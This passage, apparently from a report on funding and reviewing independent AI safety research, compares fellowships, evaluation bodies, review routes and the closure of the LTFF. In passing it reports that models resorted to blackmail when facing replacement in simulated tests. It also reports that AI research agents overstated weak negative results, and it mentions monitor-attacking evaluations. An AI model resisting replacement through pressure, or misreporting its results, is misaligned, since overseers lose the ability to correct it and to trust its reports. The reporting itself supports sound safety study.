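MATS's autumn 2026 cohort is easy to compare with SASH because it started a week later and was due to end on the same day. MATS paid US$5,000 a month, about 28% more than SASH. It also allowed each fellow $2,000 a week for compute, or $20,000 over ten weeks. SASH's limit is $30,000 per project, so two fellows working together would have up to $15,000 each, which is still more than enough for many experiments.

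SASH did not announce a cohort size in its call for applications, so the selection rate is unknown. Eleven weeks is too short for most projects to go through peer review. If SASH waited as long as MATS did after its 2024 extension, it would count publications in about May 2027.

### Five programmes compared

The Cape Town programme is the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which studies how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. It ran from January to April 2026 with ten fellows. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that about one applicant in 100 got a place. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027.

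| | Pay | Length | Compute | Place | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | $1,600 a week, plus housing | 12 weeks | Up to $16,000 a month | Berkeley or London | 5.5% (summer 2026) |
| Singapore | S$5,000 a month, plus housing | 11 weeks | Up to $30,000 per project | Singapore | – |
| Cape Town | About $3,100 a month, plus housing | 3 months | About $400 per fellow, plus donated computer time | Cape Town | About 1% |
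| Anthropic | Stipend, set in each job advertisement | 4 months | About $15,000 a month | – | About 1.6% |
| OpenAI | Monthly stipend | Nearly 5 months | Credits for using its models | Berkeley or remote | – |

The Cape Town pay and compute figures are estimates from the budget the organisers posted on Manifund. The organisers put the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow, with 46% for the stipend and 2% for compute. That is only $1,300 more than the stipend MATS now pays each fellow.

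The acceptance rate for Anthropic comes from a forum post that Larkin cites. The same post puts most selective full-time programmes at between 3% and 10%. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean better fellows. Cape Town had more than 1,000 candidates for ten places, and a programme can easily attract that many if the first application form is short and the topic is popular.

### Who chooses the question

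Wentworth wrote that independent researchers usually set their own agendas, but fellows rarely do. At MATS, applicants choose a stream and then work out a project within it. Anthropic's mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and develop it with their mentors. In Cape Town, fellows worked on topics that fit the Cooperative AI Foundation's research aims, though donors could pay for someone to study another subject.

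Working with a mentor is often good for a beginner, because the mentor can offer a question that is worth asking and small enough to answer in three months. It is much less attractive to someone who already has an unfashionable idea, because they first have to find a mentor who believes in it.

For the December 2026 survey, Garg collected the public lists of projects and mentor streams at MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and the Pivotal fellowship, and labelled each entry with its research themes to find out which kinds of research the field is training newcomers to do. Garg describes a fellowship project as "more like a bet than a menu", because a senior researcher has decided that this particular work deserves a newcomer's time.

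Project lists are good evidence of what mentors want, and they are available before anyone has published a result. But they don't show how many people work on each theme, since one stream may take five fellows and another none. They also miss changes to projects after the first few weeks. The four programmes do not include those at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the analysis cannot show whether companies steer newcomers towards different questions.

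The companies' own descriptions suggest they favour experiments. Anthropic offers empirical questions that match its research priorities, and OpenAI prefers work grounded in empirical evidence. MATS has a separate theory track, so a mathematician has a better chance there.

Researchers who want a salary without giving up their own agenda can apply for the MATS Residency. It lasts 6 to 24 months and, according to Larkin, pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year. Residents have advisers from government institutes and AI companies, and must spend at least a third of their time at a MATS office. Many independent researchers say they want something close to this, but MATS takes at most 30 residents a year. It will have to choose them largely on work they have already done, so most people would need a grant or a fellowship first.

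### Moving, and applying again

Most of these programmes would be of little use to someone who works independently to avoid moving. SASH requires fellows to live in Singapore throughout. MATS strongly prefers people to come to Berkeley or London and considers remote work case by case, depending mainly on the mentor. MATS can arrange American J1 visas but offers no visa support for London. OpenAI lets fellows work remotely, which makes its programme the easiest of the five for someone with a family or a lease.

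MATS has good reason to want fellows in the same place, because they learn from each other as well as from their mentors. The organisers in Cape Town made the same argument when they had money for only six fellows. They wanted 12 to 15 because they thought such a small group would lose much of that benefit.

Anyone without an extension has to find another source of income, which is harder because many programmes close applications months before they begin. A Singapore fellow who wanted to go on to MATS in January 2027 had to apply by 6 September, two weeks before the Singapore fellowship started, so the application could not include any work done there. If accepted, the fellow would still have no stipend for more than six weeks, between 4 December and 19 January. Anthropic's deadline for its own January cohort was 18 October, when the Singapore fellow would have had four weeks of work to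 describe.

Other fellowships involve similar waits. OpenAI closed applications on 3 May for a programme that began in mid-September, and planned to tell successful applicants by 25 July. MATS also starts about nineteen weeks after its application deadline. An independent researcher whose grant ends in a month therefore cannot rely on a fellowship as emergency income, and needs savings or a faster funder.

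### Fellowships at AI companies

Companies can offer their fellows access to staff who work on the most advanced models, a large compute budget and a possible job. More than 35% of Anthropic's past fellows joined the company full-time to work on safety, and over 65% of all its fellows have published work from the programme. Anthropic's fellowship may well be the best of the five for someone who wants to work there.

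Anthropic's financial advantage is smaller than it looks. Its fellowship's compute budget of about $15,000 a month is slightly below the maximum for a technical project at MATS. The Astra Fellowship, which the nonprofit Constellation runs in Berkeley, offers a similar compute budget and pays fellows $8,400 a month for five months, considerably more than MATS does.

Fellowships also vary in the access they give. OpenAI's fellows get mentors from its staff and credits for its models, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that they cannot use the company's internal systems. They can test how a model behaves, as a paying customer could, but can't use those systems to examine how OpenAI trained it or what its staff found before release. A fellow therefore depends somewhat on OpenAI without seeing much more of it than other outsiders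 do.

The main worry is that fellows have even more reason than other job-seekers to avoid embarrassing the company, since it pays them and its staff help choose their projects and write their references. This can matter even if nobody suppresses a paper, because a mentor can avoid pitching a project that might embarrass the company, and no outsider would know.

Some of the work at Anthropic counts against the strongest version of this worry. Its fellows tested 16 leading models in a simulated office and found that models from several companies would resort to blackmail or other harmful behaviour when they faced replacement, a result that reflects badly on the industry. Another fellow developed a way to block whole classes of attack on a model's safeguards after seeing only a few examples, and Anthropic made it a key part of its protections. An outsider without access to the company would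 have found it harder to get such a method adopted. But Anthropic chose these two projects for a recruitment page, and both fit its existing research agenda, so they can't show how it would treat a fellow who wanted to argue that it should delay its next model.

OpenAI has said less about what it will do with its fellows' results. *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (Waters, 2026) says that the company gave no details of how findings would affect product decisions, and that such fellows usually have no authority over releases. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* notes that the announcement came hours after a *New Yorker* investigation reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. The timing is weak evidence that the fellowship was a response to the article, because a programme with an outside office and five months of funding must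 have taken more than a few hours to plan. But temporary fellows without access to internal systems cannot do the work of a permanent safety team.

Joining a nonprofit programme only partly avoids this dependence, since many MATS mentors work for the same companies. But a MATS fellow receives the stipend from someone else and can choose a mentor from a university or a nonprofit. That seems safer for anyone who expects to criticise a particular company. A company fellowship makes more sense for someone who needs the company's help with their work or would like to be hired there.

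### Who pays for the fellowships

A fellowship can replace a grant for the researcher, but the fellowship itself still needs funding. Anthropic and OpenAI can use their own money, while most nonprofit programmes have to raise theirs from donors. At its winter 2027 rate, MATS would spend about $2.3 million on stipends for a cohort of 120. If all 120 had technical projects and used their full compute budgets, compute would add nearly $5.8 million.

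The organisers in Cape Town published details of how they funded a smaller programme. By autumn 2025 they had $30,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a pledge of $100,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation. The pledge depended on their raising another $35,000, though they expected the foundation to drop that condition. Together, the grant and the pledge would cover six fellows at $20,500 each. The organisers asked for more on Manifund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed. AI Safety South Africa, the nonprofit that ran the programme, had received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for its general costs.

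Of the $20,500, about $9,430 was for the stipend and $3,900 for accommodation, travel and meals, so roughly 65% reached the fellow in cash or in kind. Research managers cost about $1,850 per fellow and fiscal sponsorship about $1,640. The published budget has no line for mentors, so the mentors or their employers presumably bore most of the cost of scientific supervision. A donor who gave the same $20,500 directly to a researcher would fund more months of work, but the researcher would have no mentor, research manager or colleagues nearby.

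Fellowships also appeal to large foundations, which can assess one programme and leave its staff and mentors to assess a thousand applicants. Ten places in Cape Town cost about $205,000, which is within the range Karnofsky had in mind for a project with little track record.

The number of places still depends on donors' decisions. The Cape Town organisers had mentors, an office and room for up to 15 fellows, but took ten. Some of the people they rejected may have met the mentors' standards but missed out because the money had already been committed.

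## Who checks independent research

A fellowship gives a researcher an income and a mentor, but someone outside the project still has to check the results. Hardly anyone is employed to do this. The field's best-known testers, such as METR, test AI systems rather than other people's research, so independent researchers mostly depend on conference reviewers, forum readers and other researchers with time to spare.

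### The plan, the progress and the result

Funders usually check a research plan before they pay for the work. They can reject a bad idea at this stage, but they have no results to examine yet.

Mentors and research managers check progress much more than funders do. A mentor who meets a team regularly can spot a broken experiment early enough to save the project.

Checking a result requires an outside reviewer to read the argument, examine the data or code and, ideally, rerun the experiment. Funders who review their past grants are usually not checking whether the results are correct. Sempere, for example, judged whether the LTFF's early grantees had used the money well, and a grantee can do that and still reach a false conclusion.

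### What evaluation organisations test

Evaluation organisations are outside groups that test AI companies' systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. In 2026 METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

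Apollo Research, which Manifund's regrantors funded early on, mainly tests whether models deceive the people who are supposed to control them. UK AISI tests models for skill at cyberattacks, knowledge of chemistry and biology that could help someone build a weapon, and the ability to act without human help.

None of the three advertises a service that reviews an individual researcher's paper. METR reviews other people's work, but the reviews on its website all concern AI companies. It has reviewed several Anthropic reports on the risks of the company's own models, and the methods OpenAI used to test its gpt-oss models. METR published its recommendations to OpenAI together with the company's response.

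Lack of money is probably not the reason. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which it plans to spend on testing AI systems, assessing risks and investigating incidents. A company whose systems could do great harm needs outside scrutiny more than a researcher with a six-month grant. METR also protects its independence more strictly than most individuals can. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses free access to the companies' models.

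### Building tests for pay

Independent researchers can work for evaluation organisations. METR, for example, began buying test tasks from outsiders in December 2023. It paid $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task, and had paid out more than $100,000 before it stopped taking new submissions in November 2024. Contributors had to write the task and add automated tests. METR's instructions also required them to get someone else to try the task and document the attempt.

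METR also asked contributors to keep their tasks off the public web, because a model might memorize the answers if the tasks appeared in its training data. The restriction was necessary, but it left independent researchers with little to show their next funder.

AISI ran a similar programme in the winter of 2024–25, in two stages. Applicants first sent in a design for a test, which a member of AISI's technical staff reviewed. Those who applied by the 14 December deadline might not hear back until 19 January. AISI gave successful applicants £2,000 for compute and commented on their work as they built the test, which they had to finish by 15 March. If the test met its criteria, AISI then paid £100 to £200 per hour of development, and it expected most payments to fall between £3,000 and £15,000.

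The two ways of calculating pay could give very different results. If a task took 40 hours to build but a professional could complete it in four, METR's basic rate came to $1,200, or $30 per hour of building, while AISI's came to between £4,000 and £8,000. METR sometimes paid more for especially valuable tasks. At AISI, someone whose test did not meet the criteria would have received money for compute but no pay for their work.

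Both programmes have closed, and contracts are now the more likely way to get paid. In *Pausing the Bounty*, METR invites people who want to build tasks to ask about contract work. In *Task Development Engineer*, an advertisement for a remote contract, METR asks for several years of software engineering and experience of building difficult tests. The job includes checking existing tasks for errors.

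METR has also hired people to do the tasks so it could compare their times with the performance of AI models. Its early 2025 advertisement, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. Applicants had to do well on a sample task but did not need impressive credentials. A contractor who worked the minimum of 16 hours would have earned $1,600 before bonuses, nearly as much as Le's monthly living allowance.

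Contract work at METR is hard to plan around. METR (2026) keeps a general application form open to contractors and researchers, but warns that it may not read an application for some time and might get in touch a year later. A contract also pays the researcher to work on METR's research, so the researcher's own results remain unchecked.

### How a test gets into Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals is a public collection of tests that run on AISI's free program Inspect. When AISI launched the collection in 2024, organisations were each writing their own versions of the same tests, with little peer review. It now has more than 120 tests, some with several tasks.

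Volunteers wrote much of the early code for Inspect Evals, a collection of tests. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes five-week cohorts in which one project manager oversaw five to ten engineers. Each cohort turned tests from published papers into working code, and the manager and engineers reviewed each other's work. But as the collection grew, the maintainers could no longer check every new test thoroughly without discouraging contributors. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* says that on 8 May 2026 they stopped accepting code for new tests and began listing tests that contributors host themselves.

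Suppose a researcher has written a test of whether models admit their mistakes. Inspect Evals would handle it as follows:

1. The researcher publishes the code on GitHub in a form that Inspect can run. The maintainers advise trying a few examples on a cheap model first, then gradually adding more.
2. The researcher writes a short file that describes the test and points to one exact version of the code, so that later changes cannot alter the listed test unnoticed. The file can also report how well particular models scored.
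3. Software checks that the file is complete, that the code is public and that no existing test has the same name.
4. Claude reviews the code. It checks that the test has data and a way to score answers, that the description matches what the code does, and that the code does nothing malicious, such as stealing login details.
5. If Claude blocks the test, the researcher can fix the problem or appeal to the maintainers, who can overrule it. Before adding the test to the register, a reviewer contacts anyone whom the file names as its maintainer.

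According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, contributors should expect a review within a couple of days. They receive no fee, but a grant can cover their time, as Hobbhahn's did for someone working on Inspect itself.

In this process, only the researcher has to run the test on a model before the maintainers list it, whereas METR required a trial by another person. Nobody has to decide whether a high score means that a model admits its mistakes. A listing therefore shows that the code looks sound and does roughly what its description claims, which is useful but much less than a review of the research would show.

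The new system helps independent researchers in one respect, because an unknown researcher can now get a test listed much more easily. The maintainers previously preferred tests from major AI companies, credible academic groups and well-known safety organisations, and generally rejected tests that an individual had designed and nobody had published or adopted. They no longer require new tests to meet those standards, so a listing is also weaker evidence of quality than it used to be. The maintainers plan to show users how each test does on further quality checks, and may later set a minimum standard.

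The collection has provided paid work for some of its maintainers. Jay, its head of technology and standards, wrote that AISI had contracted Arcadia Impact to run it, and that the developers worked remotely as contractors. He did not know whether it would keep hiring, because it was restructuring.

### Conferences, forums and other reviewers

Conference review is the usual check on a machine learning paper. Submission is generally free, but reviews take a long time. Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, which helps researchers without a well-known employer. Workshops, smaller meetings attached to a conference, often accept shorter papers and unfinished work.

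Conference decisions depend heavily on who happens to review the paper. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Those two figures are consistent, because if each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 25, each must have accepted 12 or 13 that the other rejected. Two committees that picked 25 papers at random would disagree on about 37, so the reviewers did better than chance, but an author can learn very little from a single rejection. Acceptance doesn't guarantee that a paper is correct either, because NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine the core arguments without verifying every line.

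The Unjournal, a nonprofit, pays experts to evaluate research that is already online. It publishes their reports and ratings instead of accepting or rejecting papers, which gives readers much more information than an acceptance does. The Unjournal concentrates on economics and other social sciences, so it suits a paper on the economic effects of AI better than an experiment on a neural network.

Forum criticism is free and can come from someone with rare knowledge. The Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research that is closely linked to LessWrong, lets other researchers comment in public, but nobody has to respond. Even evaluation organisations such as METR can benefit from unsolicited criticism. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025) questions how METR measured the time people need for its tasks. METR let people give up, mostly stopped them after eight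 hours, and averaged only the successful attempts. If four people would need 4, 6, 10 and 12 hours, only the first two finish in time, so the average is 5 hours instead of 8. The critic knew the process first-hand from building one of METR's tasks, but METR could not have counted on such a person writing in.

Researchers can also ask an AI system to review a draft. Kirgis and colleagues tried the Stanford Agentic Reviewer and the CMU Paper Reviewer, which are free, and refine.ink, which costs about $60 per review. These tools can find real faults but can also disagree. The Stanford tool recommended accepting early drafts that the others criticised harshly.

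Replication is the most direct check, because someone else repeats the work and sees whether they get the same result. It takes at least as much compute as the original experiment, and funders rarely pay for it. AI systems may make part of it much cheaper, since they are far better than they were two years ago at reproducing published research from its code and data. But rerunning the same code can show only whether the numbers come out the same, not whether the experiment was well designed.

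| Check | Cost to the researcher | Wait | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference review | Submission usually free | About three months | Core arguments |
| Inspect Evals listing | Free | A couple of days for a first review | Code and description of a test |
| The Unjournal | Free | – | Mainly social science |
| Forum comments | Free | No fixed time | Whatever interests readers |
| AI review tools | Free to about $60 | – | The written paper |
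| Replication | Free if someone else pays | No fixed time | Whether the result appears again |

### Two AI-written papers and their expert reviewers

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research, which cannot be scored automatically. They did not trust conference review to judge this, so they gave an AI agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and asked members of the original teams to review its work. The papers were not public, so the agent could not look up the answers. The reviewers had already spent months on the same questions.

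One question, from researchers at UK AISI, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other, from a team including Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model access, separate credits for running experiments, and full use of the web.

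Both reviewers rejected the papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the other a 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashed machines, which most of the study's collaborators had not expected. But they tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too soon and presented weak negative results as important findings. Nguyen objected that one agent had tried a few signals, failed, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

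The persona paper shows why checking the plan is not enough. The agent's first ideas resembled the original team's, so a funder would probably have liked them. It had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, which a mentor might well have noticed. By the time an expert saw the finished paper, it was too late to start again.

The agent had a separate AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper. This reviewer gave the first draft 3 out of 10 and demanded stronger experiments. The agent then ran more, including a comparison with a rival method that had the same training budget, which overturned the paper's main claim. Still, the reviewer was less independent than a person outside the project would be.

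More often, the agents responded to criticism by adding caveats. Their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers found many of the weaknesses the human experts later identified, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents did not rethink their projects, even though each had more than half of its model budget left. Both final papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The study's leaders acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting that AI systems would soon improve themselves in a runaway process. The researchers repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but could not test Anthropic's strongest model. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the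 study is better evidence about how to check AI-written research than about what the latest systems can do.

### Why cheap papers make checking scarcer

Model access for the agents cost roughly $1,000 for one paper and roughly $1,200 for the other, and running the experiments cost extra. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because a thorough review takes an expert several days. At the $100 an hour that METR offered its contractors, two eight-hour days of reviewing would cost $1,600, more than the model access for either paper.

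As models get cheaper, one person can produce more papers, but experts can't read them any faster. If submissions double and the number of reviewers stays the same, each paper gets half as much attention or authors wait longer. Conference submissions had already outgrown the supply of qualified reviewers before AI systems could write papers.

When papers are easy to produce, acceptance also becomes less informative. Suppose reviewers wrongly accept 5% of bad papers. Someone who submits 40 bad papers can expect two acceptances, and has an 87% chance of at least one. If they mention only the acceptances, readers will think their method works.

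Some developers have been more open about their failures. The team behind AI Scientist-v2, an automated system, submitted three papers to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports all four of its attempts to automate a whole research project, which is much more informative than reporting only the one that succeeded. Three failed partway through, and the fourth produced a paper that a venue for AI-written research accepted.

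Independent researchers may suffer most from this shortage. Reviewers with too much to read look for quick signs of quality, such as a famous employer. The old Inspect Evals preference for tests from established organisations was a reasonable way to save time, but it put individuals at a disadvantage however good their work was. The maintainers now also protect reviewers' time in ways that don't favour anyone's employer, by asking contributors to test AI-written code themselves before submitting it and to answer human reviewers in their own words.

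AI reviewers could take over some of the work, but Kirgis and colleagues could not establish how reliable they are. Both papers they reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate as one that recognised quality. For now, an author can sensibly use these tools to find obvious faults before asking a person to read the paper.

Funders could also pay for a review directly. Adding about 10% to Le's $15,520 request, or $1,600, would buy two days of an expert's time at METR's rate. The funder should choose the reviewer, because a researcher who wants a favorable review would be tempted to hire a friend.

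## August 2026: the Long-Term Future Fund closes

On 11 August 2026, Caleb Parikh announced that he and the other managers of the LTFF were stepping back and that the fund would close. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, he explained that donors had trusted these particular managers with their money, so it seemed wrong to hand the fund to other people. The same day, EA Funds opened a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, with Lowe Lundin as its full-time head. Independent researchers can apply to it, but its staff are most interested in helping to start new organisations.

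The LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or about $42,700 each on average. It paid out roughly half of that money between January 2022 and March 2024.

### Who decided

Parikh wrote that the managers had decided to close the fund, while EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* says that EA Funds decided. Both accounts may be true, because the managers could resign, but the Centre for Effective Altruism, which owned EA Funds, had to decide what to do with the fund they left.

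The Centre had been considering a change for more than a year. In April 2025, Parikh and the Centre's leaders announced in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that EA Funds would rejoin the Centre, from which it had separated in 2020. They said they would consider renaming any fund whose staff or methods changed sharply, and thought this most likely to happen to the LTFF. In February 2026, Zach and Oscar, the Centre's chief executive and chief of staff, wrote in *Building sustainable momentum* that they expected to relaunch the LTFF with a new name, a new scope and a full-time chair. The fund would stay in "maintenance mode" until they hired one. The Centre would therefore probably have ended the part-time arrangement even if every manager had wanted to stay.

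Parikh did not want a new team to keep the old name. He thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of the people who had run it, and that newcomers should not start with a reputation they had not earned, good or bad.

### Dividing the last $3.7 million

The managers set aside about $2.8 million, three-quarters of the balance, for existing applications and other projects within the LTFF's scope. At the fund's average grant size, that would pay for about 65 more grants. They gave the remaining amount, about $0.9 million, to the Transformative AI Fund so that it could make grants before it had raised any money of its own.

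The second payment is a little awkward because, when they announced the merger, Caleb and colleagues promised that the Centre would not move money given to one fund into another. Parikh treats the transfer as an ordinary seed grant, made through the usual process and within the LTFF's scope. That probably keeps the promise, but it still gives a quarter of the money to a team the donors never chose, which was his own objection to passing on the whole fund. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, counts the transfer as a good sign in its *Transformative AI Fund*, since the managers could have spent the money themselves.

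The managers planned to distribute much of their own share through Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders consider the same applications. Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, had just started it. To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, Lightcone waived its 5% fee on the LTFF's contribution, which would have been $140,000 on the full $2.8 million. A commenter welcomed this but pointed out that the more important conflict concerns who gets the money, because in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter thought this inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. Waiving a fee doesn't reduce that bias, and publishing each evaluator's connections to the recipients would help more.

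The final balance may grow slightly. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), the LTFF would still receive part of the donations made to that fund before October 2026, and its managers would hold a last grant round late in the year.

People with open LTFF applications did not have to start again. If applicants had allowed the fund to share their applications, the managers sent the applications to Lightcone Commons and might also pass promising ones to Lundin's team. Parikh promised everyone else a decision too. Applicants who had refused permission could still receive the managers' own money, but would have to approach the other funders separately.

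### Other funders and other work

Parikh's first reason for leaving was that the LTFF had become less necessary. Few other funders made AI safety grants in 2017, but by 2026 several were making large numbers of them for technical research, policy, career changes and building the field. Many people were also working out how to give away billions of dollars from employees of AI companies.

Even with more money available, other funders may not support the same people. In *A qualitative case for LTFF* (2024), another LTFF manager doubted that a full replacement would appear soon, because proposed alternatives tended to fail quickly or do less than planned. The manager was glad that others were taking over some of the work, especially career development, but valued the LTFF for supporting independent voices. Programmes that pay for career changes do little for researchers who have already changed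 career and want to keep working alone.

Although rich donors had more to give than ever, small donors were losing a second option at about the same time, because Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund was also closing. Since 2023, Giving What We Can had relied on that fund and the LTFF, both of which it had checked and recommended, to spend the money it collected for reducing catastrophic risks. It approached eight possible replacements, but only one, which funds nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready for evaluation in 2026.

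The managers also had other work they considered more valuable. Parikh gives Habryka's new platform as an example. Some managers planned to keep making grants part-time, on that platform or at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, after leaving a fund that had to work within the Centre's legal and practical limits.

### What makes a grant to an individual awkward

Parikh wrote that most LTFF grants were well within what the Centre could do. But many of those he was most excited about went to individuals or companies, or came close to political advocacy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal or reputational risks for the Centre.

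American charities are allowed to pay individuals. The tax authority confirmed this in IRS's *Rev. Rul. 56-304* (1956), provided that the payment serves the charity's purposes and the charity keeps records to prove it. Suppose a charity pays a researcher $30,000 to spend six months studying how AI models deceive their users. For that one grant, it should record:

- the researcher's name and address, and the amount
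- the purpose of the grant
- how it selected the researcher
- any relationship between the researcher and the charity's members, officers or trustees, a major donor or the donor's family, or a company that a major donor controls.

The money will mostly go on the researcher's rent and food, which are private benefits. The charity must therefore be able to show that it paid for these to support the research, and that the research is meant to benefit the public. CICF's *Can charitable dollars go to support individuals?*, a community foundation's guide for donors, adds that the charity should select people by objective criteria and make sure the money goes to the charitable purpose. If the charity instead gave the $30,000 to a registered nonprofit that employed the researcher, the nonprofit would itself have a legal duty to spend it charitably.

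The person approving a grant has to write down why it is charitable, not just believe that it is. *Legal notes international payments fiscal sponsorship*, from Manifold, the company whose sister charity is Manifund, acknowledges this and suggests requiring a comment to explain each approval.

This paperwork adds proportionally more to the cost of small grants. For example, if checking and documenting a grant took $1,000 of staff time, that would add 20% to the cost of a $5,000 grant but only 0.2% to that of a $500,000 grant. Grants abroad can also involve a second country's rules. When the merger was announced, EA Funds made grants internationally and had a turnover above $10 million a year, but had only two full-time employees.

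Applicants noticed these difficulties in 2025. The charity stopped processing new grant recommendations in June and July because of the merger, and it warned that requests sent after 9 May would wait until at least 1 August. Someone who applied on 10 May had to wait at least 83 days before the charity would begin to process a grant. After the pause, the LTFF gave priority to registered American and British charities for "operational reasons" and asked everyone else to allow extra time, according to EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update*. On the same web page, EA Funds still told applicants that it usually made grants within 21 days.

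The Animal Welfare Fund, another of the four funds, accepted every kind of applicant throughout this backlog. That suggests the law was not the only obstacle, although that fund usually supports organisations, which are easier to pay.

Parikh found that he was gradually coming to consider only what the Centre could manage. He thought the Centre's caution was reasonable but did not want to work that way, and he believed other managers felt the same. He also wrote that the new fund would not inherit the problem, which seems too optimistic because the fund belongs to the same charity and faces the same rules. The new fund may cope better, because the Centre's operations team, which handles grants and legal work, grew from 5 people to 16 during 2025. The Centre is also trying to improve how it processes unusual grants, all of which remain within the new fund's scope.

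### What the Transformative AI Fund offers

Lundin previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and co-founded Impact Academy, now called SteadRise. When the fund opened, he was hiring a programme officer who would spend more than 80% of their time on grants. Parikh stayed on as an adviser.

| | LTFF in 2025 | Transformative AI Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Usual grant | $5,000 to $100,000 | $10,000 to $150,000 |
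| Subject | The long-term future, mostly AI | AI, including its effects on biological and nuclear risks |
| Who decides | Mostly part-time managers | Full-time staff |
| Decision time given to applicants | Usually 21 days | None yet |
| Public reports | Irregular | Quarterly |

The new fund mainly supports technical AI safety and AI governance, along with forecasting and efforts to build the field. It will also consider a few projects on how people might flourish after AI transforms society, or on whether AI systems could be sentient. Grants above $300,000 should be rare, and Lundin expects none above about $1 million for the foreseeable future.

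A request like Le's, for $15,520, falls near the bottom of the usual range. The LTFF would consider requests for as little as $1,000. The new fund's typical minimum is $10,000, though this isn't strict. An applicant who needs $3,000 could still apply, but might do better with a Manifund regrantor.

Anyone can apply at any time, without an introduction. Parikh particularly wanted to preserve this, and it matters most to people whom no regrantor knows. The seed grant won't pay for many of them, though. About $900,000 is enough for 36 grants of $25,000 or six of $150,000, whereas the LTFF received around 90 applications a month in early 2023. Lundin therefore needs to raise money quickly, and without a recommendation from Giving What We Can. It lists the fund but won't evaluate it until the fund has made enough grants to review, probably in early 2027.

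The fund has promised to list its grants in a public database, explain a representative selection of them, and include any confidential grants in its totals. This is an improvement on the LTFF, whose detailed reports lapsed for long periods. The fund's first report is due before the end of 2026, and no figures for its grants or response times were available in early October. Lundin did not want to announce a target response time until he was sure of meeting it, and warned that replies would be slower in the first few months. His caution is sensible given how often the LTFF missed its published deadlines, but for now applicants can't plan around an expected reply date.

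### Founders and researchers

The new fund's staff expect far more money to reach AI safety soon, and doubt that the field has enough organisations to use it well. An organisation can use more money than a researcher working alone, who can use only one income and some compute, because it can hire people and run several projects. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* argues that the field already has many fellowships and training courses, but does less to start the organisations that would employ the people they train. Big funders usually want an established organisation, so a new one needs someone else to pay for its first few months, and a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot happens.

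The argument is strong, and the fund could help independent researchers who would rather have a job. If it started ten organisations and each hired four researchers, 40 people would no longer need to apply for grants. Some independent researchers also want to build something larger, as Hoogland did with Timaeus.

It is less encouraging for someone who only wants to do research. Suppose two people each ask for $60,000, one to spend a year on a mathematical theory of how AI agents form goals and the other to run a three-month pilot of a new research group. Even if their ideas are equally good, the research group could later use millions of dollars and employ a dozen people, while the theorist will probably need another $60,000 next year. A funder who wants to increase how much money the field can use has a clear reason to choose the pilot.

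Individuals are still eligible, and the fund says it supports both technical research and the training of researchers. Someone asking for their first grant to test a new idea should fit quite well. A researcher in the third year of the same agenda is a harder case, because the fund mostly wants to help people start new projects. The LTFF was also reluctant to renew grants, but it paid Turner and Collman several times each for continuing research. The new fund's first reports should show how it treats people like them, if the reports separate renewals from first grants.

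Another risk is that researchers will found organisations because funders seem to want them to. Someone who is good at interpretability may then spend half the week on payroll, hiring and fundraising, which an employer would otherwise have done. An applicant who does not want to run an organisation should say so, and ask for money for a defined piece of research with an end date instead.

### People who do the work, or people who answer quickly

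Parikh and the Centre disagree about who should judge applications. The LTFF relied mostly on people with other jobs in the field, as Manifund does. The Centre wants each of its funds to have a full-time leader.

Parikh doubts that more hours spent evaluating applications would do much to help the field spend billions of dollars well. He thinks the field needs people who notice important things that others have missed and act on them. He considers full-time grantmakers badly placed to do this because they have little direct contact with research or with building organisations. Without years of experience in a subject, they also struggle to trust their own judgement enough to back an idea that others look down on.

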